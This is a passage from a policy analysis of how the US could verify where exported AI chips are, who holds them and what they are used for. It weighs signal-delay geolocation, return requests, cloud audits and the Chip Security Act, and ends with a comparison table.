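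The locations of some AI chips are already public. BIS could ask to see Harbin Institute of Technology's eight A100s, for example, or the two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school. But the visits would depend on China's Ministry of Commerce, which has little reason to help the US build a case against two of China's leading defence universities.

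## What technical and commercial monitoring could reveal

An inspector may see a server for a few hours a year. Other methods check chips remotely, or check the companies that buy them and rent them out. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods, including physical inspections, that they think the US could put in place within about a year. They sort the methods by whether each one verifies where a chip is, who has it or what it is used for.

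A method rated "high" is difficult to evade even for a well-funded buyer with state backing. A sophisticated buyer could evade one rated "medium", and a moderately well-funded company could evade one rated "low" alone. Three of the six methods for checking location are rated high: on-site inspections, random return requests and measuring signal delay. The two methods for checking users are both rated medium. Among the methods for checking use, audits of cloud providers are rated medium, and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business is rated low.

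Avellar and Grunewald state that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not tests. Some ratings look generous. They rate inspections high even though they describe the replica servers in the Super Micro case, and they rate signal delay high even though they list several ways to defeat it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is an unreliable way to track chips. Satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and they are easy to fake, for as little as $200 according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The alternative is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a message.

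A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret cryptographic key and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. The landmark records how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond. If a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel from a landmark to the chip and back, it has covered at most 1,000 km, so the chip is within 500 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Measurements from several landmarks each give a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

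A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a busy network can delay the answer from a nearby chip. This matters less for export controls, because an honest owner only has to show that the chip isn't in a restricted country. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, because the signal would need about 20 milliseconds. The test is much harder to pass in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away and the answer would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds.

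IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 km. That is often enough to identify a country, but it could not distinguish a management school from a missile laboratory on the same campus.

The method is cheap compared with the hardware it would protect. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The upper figure would buy about 44 servers at the price in the EarthMade case. Jacob Feldgoise co-wrote a September 2026 study by the Georgetown research centre CSET. He told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

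But a chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Smugglers can move it while it is still boxed, and nobody will notice until it fails to report. US authorities have partly filled this gap by hiding trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the servers themselves, according to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. This works for shipments already under suspicion, but it is hardly practical for every server.

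A determined owner can also defeat the measurement. Adding delay hides where a chip is, and an unusually fast private line can make the chip look closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary network speeds. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of keys. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

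CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* still considers signal delay, backed by physical inspections, the most workable approach. It expects the method to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. A chip that stops responding would be a lead, for example, but an investigator would have to find out whether it had broken down, moved to an isolated network or gone to China.

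### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses communication delays between the chips and servers Nvidia runs, and which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Older hardware is therefore likely to remain unmonitored, since a laboratory with smuggled A100s has no reason to install an update that would monitor them.

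On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI chips to use its free program Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes the program as a way to verify the location and identity of its products. It currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is fewer than the 136,000 Megaspeed alone imported.

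The requirement could catch a cloud company that has sent some of its chips to China, but only if Nvidia compares the number of chips reporting with the number the company bought, because the company could install the program on every machine it still has and report nothing unusual. If the company bought through intermediaries, Nvidia may not know how many chips to expect. The requirement also doesn't cover universities or small resellers.

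Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Options include signal delay and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could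 prepare for them. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest this weakness is serious.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

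The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the bill on 3 December, along with other chip export bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the text includes the Chip Security Act and was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, then to final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The negotiators may have changed the March wording.

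If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide who does the checking. CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first. It also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales, and wants an independent organisation to run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Asking for chips back

A much simpler method is to ask owners to send in chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register of exported chips and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff would check that it was genuine and return it. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

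Data centres already remove faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examined the original. Creating the register would be harder, because none exists and foreign resellers would have to report their sales. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

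Experts disagree about this method. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly, but CSET's researchers concluded that only signal delay and physical inspections were good enough, and that mail-in checks were not secure enough. CSET has the stronger case if embassy staff only read labels. Making each chip sign a message with its secret key would address much of the objection, but would require more equipment and training.

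### Screening buyers before a sale

Exporters screen buyers to try to establish who they are before shipping any chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, owners, directors, data centre addresses and intended use, and a statement that the use isn't military. It would then compare the names with the Entity List and other US lists. Commercial databases such as WireScreen's can help find hidden owners, if their records are complete and up to date.

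Independent auditors could check that exporters do this. BIS could also automatically compare the screening reports with export records and flag any large customer without a report.

Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business would also happen before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting this check to orders above a certain size, which would spare small customers but miss most of the university purchases in the procurement records.

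Both checks can prevent a sale, but neither shows where the chips go afterwards. A patient buyer can also set up or acquire a company whose business fits the order.

### A defence university and a small reseller

Northwestern Polytechnical University's purchase of two H200s for its management school is a useful test case for these methods. How the seller, Shaanxi Bosuan, got the chips is unknown. In one hypothetical route, a server maker sold them to a data centre company in Malaysia, which sold them to a trader, who sold them to Bosuan.

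The server maker would have screened the Malaysian company and perhaps found nothing wrong. It would not have seen Bosuan or the university. Bosuan could easily have found its customer on the Entity List, but it had little reason to look.

Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business would have revealed even less. Cloud services are a plausible use for a Malaysian data centre company, as teaching is for a management school. Both declarations could be true even if the sale was illegal.

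A return request would have gone to the Malaysian company. When the company failed to produce the chip, BIS would have learned that the chip was missing and that the company needed investigating, but would not have learned the university's name.

Measuring signal delay could have revealed a little more if the chips supported it and the university had connected them to the internet. The chips' responses would have arrived too slowly to prove that they were in Malaysia, and measurements from other landmarks might have pointed to China, though not to a particular campus in Xi'an. If the university had kept the chips offline, BIS would have known only that they weren't responding.

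If the chips had instead entered China lawfully under another company's licence, a system that checked only whether they were in the approved country would have raised no alarm. Even a return request might have failed, because the university could have lent a chip back to the licensed company for a few days.

None of these methods would have shown whether the management school ran language models on company accounts or lent its machine to an aircraft designer.

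### Auditing cloud providers

The same university's cybersecurity school rented its H200s, so an auditor could have examined the cloud provider's records instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating how much computing each customer has used:

total operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The school's two contracts covered sixteen H200s for seven months, or about 18.3 million seconds. An H200 has a peak speed of about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as an H100. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips average 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 988 trillion × 0.4 × 18.3 million × 16, or about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is just over 1% of 10²⁵, the number of training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

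The result depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. If the provider didn't measure utilisation, the auditor would have to assume a figure or estimate it from the electricity used. The total at 60% is three times the total at 20%. Peak speed also depends on the type of arithmetic. Many physics simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which an H200 does at no more than about 67 trillion operations a second, so using the 16-bit figure would overstate the work about fifteenfold.

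A customer can also divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only a modest total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Their formula suits a limit on work done over a period. For a limit on capacity, such as the one in the November 2026 rule on remote access, counting the chips available to a customer is enough.

Even an accurate total doesn't show what the chips were used for. If one customer used sixteen H200s for seven months to simulate airflow around a missile, and another used the same number for as long to simulate how possible drugs attach to a protein, an auditor would calculate the same total for both at equal utilisation.

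Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers could therefore miss them.

### Inferring the type of work

Different kinds of computing leave different traces in a data centre's monitoring records. Training a large AI model, for example, typically keeps many chips busy at once and sends a lot of data between them. In theory, an auditor could use such patterns to estimate what a customer was doing without seeing the customer's data or code.

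*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that researchers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. It was 95% accurate across ten types of model. But this was in a cooperative setting, and no systematic test has measured how well the method works when users disguise their jobs. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training across several providers.

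Electricity use alone reveals much less. Training BLOOM, a large language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be noticeable at many sites. But power readings can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would cause false alarms. A server with eight H100s draws only about 10 kilowatts, so a laboratory's machine would be hard to detect from a building's electricity meter.

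More important, the 95% figure is for recognising AI training, not military work. Training on tumour scans can leave almost the same traces as training on radar images of warships, because the difference is in the images, which these methods are designed not to examine.

Even a detector for military work would raise many false alarms if such work were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs in a data centre are military, and that the detector judges 95% of jobs correctly. It would flag 95 of the military jobs but also 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

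Some researchers want chips to measure their own use. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power consumption, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which might take another four years to become common. Secure meters would make the usage totals more trustworthy but wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

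### Objections from Nvidia, China and lawful buyers

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* correctly notes that neither measuring signal delay nor the Chip Security Act requires them. But Nvidia's worry about what might come next has some basis. IAPS mentions that regulators could use the information to disable or slow down chips whose location nobody can verify.

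Privacy is a weaker objection to location checks than to the other methods. Knowing that a chip is somewhere within 500 km of Singapore reveals little about its owner, though an expert quoted in Marketplace (2025) thinks many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the data and would alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This addresses concerns about government surveillance better than concerns about Nvidia, which would learn even more about its customers if it ran the system.

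Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive design, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. The checks show whether the group is still together without revealing where it is. They could detect that someone had removed a few servers, but might not detect a move of the whole data centre.

Trade secrets matter more for audits of cloud providers. A competitor that learned a company's total computing over six months could infer that the company is about to release a large model. The usual reply is that auditors need only the chip-hours, not the data or the code. This limit protects legitimate customers, but it also prevents auditors from establishing what the chips were used for. To distinguish missile work from drug research, an auditor would have to inspect the data or code that a pharmaceutical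 company most wants to keep secret.

The Chinese government also opposes location verification, according to Transformer. US authorities have hidden trackers in servers, so its suspicion is understandable. John Villasenor, another critic of the proposal, told Marketplace that making American AI harder to get gives China more reason to invest in its own. This could reduce Nvidia's lawful sales of chips such as the H200. The concern matters less for smuggled chips because their buyers already take risks to get them, though they might pay more for chips that can't report their location.

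For lawful buyers elsewhere, the burden is mainly time and paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new licence rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approved. IAPS similarly argues that checking individual chips could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries.

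Tech Policy Press published a more basic criticism, that the Chip Security Act doesn't fit the way companies build, install and move chips. For example, some data centres keep their machines off the internet for good security reasons. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill would allow on-site audits in such cases. That makes the rule workable, but the audits would have the same limits as other physical inspections.

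The table sets out how far each method can answer the three questions. Avellar and Grunewald did not rate workload inference.

| Method | Where is the chip? | Who has it? | What is it used for? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Declared destination | Declared buyer | Declared use | Low |
| On-site inspection | Building, on the day of the visit | Often | Rarely | High |
| Video inspection (fixed cameras or a guided tour) | Building, unless the video is fake | Sometimes | Rarely | Medium |
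| Random return request | Probably the country | No | No | High |
| Signal delay | Country or region, once the chip is online | No | No | High |
| Customer screening | Declared address | First buyer and its owners | Declared use | Medium |
| Audit of customer screening | No | Whether the exporter checked | No | Medium |
| Comparison with line of business | No | Whether the buyer is plausible | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low |
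| Audit of a cloud provider | The provider's data centre, if its records are accurate | Account holder | Amount of computing only | Medium |
| Workload inference | No | No | Broad type of computing, if users don't disguise it | Not rated |
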